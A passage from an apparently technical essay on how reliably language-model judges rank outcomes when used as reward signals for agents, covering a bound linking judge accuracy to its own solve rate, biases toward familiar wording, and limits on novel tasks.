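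$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + c - \frac{1-c}{k-1}\right).$$

The AUC is above one half only if $c > 1/k$, that is, only if the judge solves the problem more often than it would by guessing. If the judge and the model it judges tend to make the same mistakes, the AUC will be lower than the formula gives.

Chen and colleagues tested this by having Claude Sonnet judge answers written by Claude Haiku. On research-level mathematics problems with five options, Sonnet solved 26.7%, where guessing would solve 20%. The formula gives an AUC of at most 0.54, and the measured value was 0.49. On factual questions, Sonnet solved 56.7%, and its AUC was 0.735, below the limit of 0.78. One result exceeded the limit, with an AUC of 0.79 against a predicted 0.69 when Haiku judged the graduate science questions. However, Chen and colleagues had only one answer to each of these questions, so they couldn't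 remove the effect of easy questions.

Four judges from other companies followed the same pattern. DeepSeek-V4-flash is the most useful case because it was strong in science and weak in mathematics. It solved 73% of the science questions, with an AUC of 0.76, and 8% of the mathematics questions, with an AUC of 0.31.

The two studies are compatible. Lin and colleagues compared questions within a dataset, where a judge that gets one question wrong usually still knows a good deal about the subject. Chen and colleagues compared whole subjects, including one in which the judge barely did better than guessing. A judge can apparently grade some answers it wouldn't have found, but it needs some relevant ability. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) also finds that judges miss flawed solutions to science problems they can't solve themselves. However, *S2J* (2025) reports that models often misjudge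 answers even to problems they can solve.

These results suggest another simple check, which is to have the judge attempt the task. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, had models attempt four small programming tasks three times each and scored the attempts with hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 solved a task about merging intervals once in three attempts, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it every time. As a judge, Opus approved faulty programs for that task far more often than Haiku did. The study is small, but it shows why a designer shouldn't choose a judge by its general reputation. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) finds that models with more general and multilingual knowledge tend to judge the safety of answers better, with average correlations of 0.62 and 0.68 on two sets of prompts, but there are many exceptions.

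The check needs some adjustment for reward in games. Language models played NetHack badly but still judged it well, so a judge that can't complete a task may still be useful. Chen and colleagues limit their model to questions with a single answer and no independent standard. They accept that judging is easier when there is a quick test, such as checking the units of a result.

But the formula does apply to a single hidden rule. If only one of two keys, yellow or blue, opens the door, then $k = 2$ and the AUC equals $c$. A judge that assumes the right key only 10% of the time has an AUC of 0.1, which is close to a perfectly reversed ranking. The designer should therefore test whether the judge can work out the rules that separate good events from bad ones, and needn't ask it to play the whole game.

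### Whether judges favour predictable text

A judge might also prefer a caption because its wording is familiar. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* lists self-preference among the known biases of language-model judges, meaning that they favour their own answers. A general preference for predictable text could explain this bias, because a model's own writing is usually predictable to it. But the judge could also be favouring its own style, or accepting a wrong answer because it makes the same mistake itself, so self-preference alone doesn't show that predictability is the cause.

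If judges have this preference, it would matter most in undocumented environments, where the important events may have strange names. A judge might rank "You open the chest" above "You attune the vorl" even if attuning the vorl wins the game and the prompt explains this. The designer might conclude from the poor verdicts that the judge hadn't understood the rules.

A simple formula shows how the two influences could combine:

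$$\ln\frac{P(\text{judge picks } A)}{P(\text{judge picks } B)} = a\,(v_A - v_B) + b\,(\ell_A - \ell_B)$$

Here $v$ is the true progress that a caption describes, $\ell$ is the caption's average log-probability per token, and $a$ and $b$ measure how much each influences the judge. Suppose $a = 1$, and caption $A$ shows 1 unit more progress than the other caption but its $\ell$ is lower by 3. If $b = 0$, the judge picks $A$ 73% of the time. If $b = 0.5$, it picks $A$ only 38% of the time, although it recognises progress equally well in both cases. These numbers are invented to show how large the effect could be.

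To estimate $b$, the designer can describe each event in both plain and unusual wording and check how often the verdict changes. The two versions must give the same information and should be about the same length, since Motif's judge seemed to favor longer messages. If the verdict changes often, renaming objects in the captions may improve the reward more than adding rules to the prompt.

### From games to new tasks

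The results in games suggest a general argument about tasks unlike anything in a judge's training data:

1. To reward progress reliably, a judge has to know the consequences of events in the environment.
2. Where judged reward succeeded, the judge had learned these consequences in pretraining.
3. On a new kind of task, the judge doesn't know the consequences.
4. So its reward will be unreliable there.

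The first premise is too strong. A judge only needs to know enough to rank two observations correctly, not the consequences of every event. In Housekeep, knowing where people keep their dishes was enough. A judge can also sometimes work out a consequence it has never read about. The premise does hold when a comparison depends on a specific fact about the environment, such as what a guard's footsteps mean in NetHack.

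Some evidence supports the second premise, but no experiment has isolated the effect of pretraining. Llama 2 needed no advice about good play in NetHack, but word vectors given a single sentence of advice did about as well as a language-model judge on the early levels. In Minecraft, MineCLIP and Auto MC-Reward got much of their knowledge of the game from sources other than pretraining, so a lack of pretraining data is not enough to predict failure.

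The third premise depends on what is new about the task. Many new tasks recombine rules that people have described at length. Perhaps nobody has written about a robot sorting the recycling in a particular office, but a judge's pretraining data can cover bottles, bins and robot arms separately. TextWorld's generated adventures also recombine familiar rules, and language models judged progress in them well. Recombination can still cause errors when a task is long. If a comparison depends on five familiar rules and the judge applies each correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it applies all five correctly only 77% of the time. A more careful judge might fix this, but more pretraining data about the office wouldn't.

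Other tasks have consequences that nobody knows. Suppose an agent must choose which of several new compounds to heat first, and no one has measured how any of them behaves. The judge can't learn from pretraining or a manual which choice leads to a useful material. It can still rank a clean measurement above a spilled sample, and an experiment with a proper control above one without. But if the choice is between two well-run experiments on different compounds, the judge may have no basis for preferring one. Its verdict could then depend on which compound sounds more like successful ones in the literature, and it would be wrong wherever the new material doesn't follow the usual pattern.

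A judge's reward will be unreliable for comparisons that depend on a consequence the judge doesn't know and can't work out. How much this harms the agent depends on how common these comparisons are and on whether the judge guesses, abstains or confidently applies the wrong rule.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is that people also lack experience of a new task, so it is unfair to hold this against language models. Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025) compared language models with people in *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, using data from four studies of apps that help people stop smoking or improve their wellbeing. Five open language models and a group of human raters read a description of a user and of what the app did next, such as adding a message from a human coach. They predicted the reward, for example how much effort the user would put into the next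 activity, and how the user's state would change.

The best language models did about as well as the human raters overall. Most of the raters were students or part of a convenience sample, so experts might have done better. In one study, the raters' reward estimates were less accurate than assuming the average reward every time. Estimates based on 40 to 200 real observations of each action were more accurate than those from the raters or any model.

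This partly supports the reply. If a designer would otherwise ask people with no experience of the task, using a language model may not make the reward worse. But neither gives a reliable reward, and a small amount of real data was better than both.

A second reply is that someone can often write the rules down. A short explanation was enough in Eldrow, but long, complicated rules, such as laws, are harder to apply. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on public procurement. The models could quote legal rules but couldn't apply them coherently to a dispute, and their average accuracy on substance was below 40%. When another language model graded the exam, its marks differed substantially from the human examiners'.

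A judge did much better in another legal study, *Beyond Case Law* (2026). A language model graded GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes and agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time. When they disagreed, the judge was usually too strict. It rejected answers that the raters accepted in 10.8% of cases and accepted answers that they rejected in only 0.9%. The raters had the official answer to each question and the relevant documents, so they could grade reliably without specialist legal training.

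The contrast between the two studies suggests that designers should write down what counts as progress in typical situations, as well as the rules. It doesn't prove that official answers make the difference, because the studies differ in many ways. Designers can't write down the rules or what counts as progress for a task whose consequences nobody knows.

Other methods can check parts of a task. For example, if a mathematician writes a proof in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, a computer can check every step, whether or not any judge has read about the theorem. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. If the proof is in ordinary prose, a judge has to find the mistakes itself, and Chen and colleagues' results give little reason to trust it when the problem is beyond its ability.

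However, if the computer only checks finished proofs, an agent gets no reward until it finds a correct one. When the proof is difficult, this is the sparse-reward problem that judges are supposed to solve. The computer can also check whether an intermediate result is true, but not whether it brings the agent closer to the theorem. The agent still needs a judge to estimate that, and the estimate may be wrong.

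A designer can limit the damage from the judge's mistakes by giving a larger reward for results the computer has checked and a smaller one for results the judge rates as promising. The checked results also provide new pairs whose correct order is known. Once the agent has proved a theorem, the designer can see which intermediate results the proof used and test whether the judge had ranked them above the ones it didn't use.
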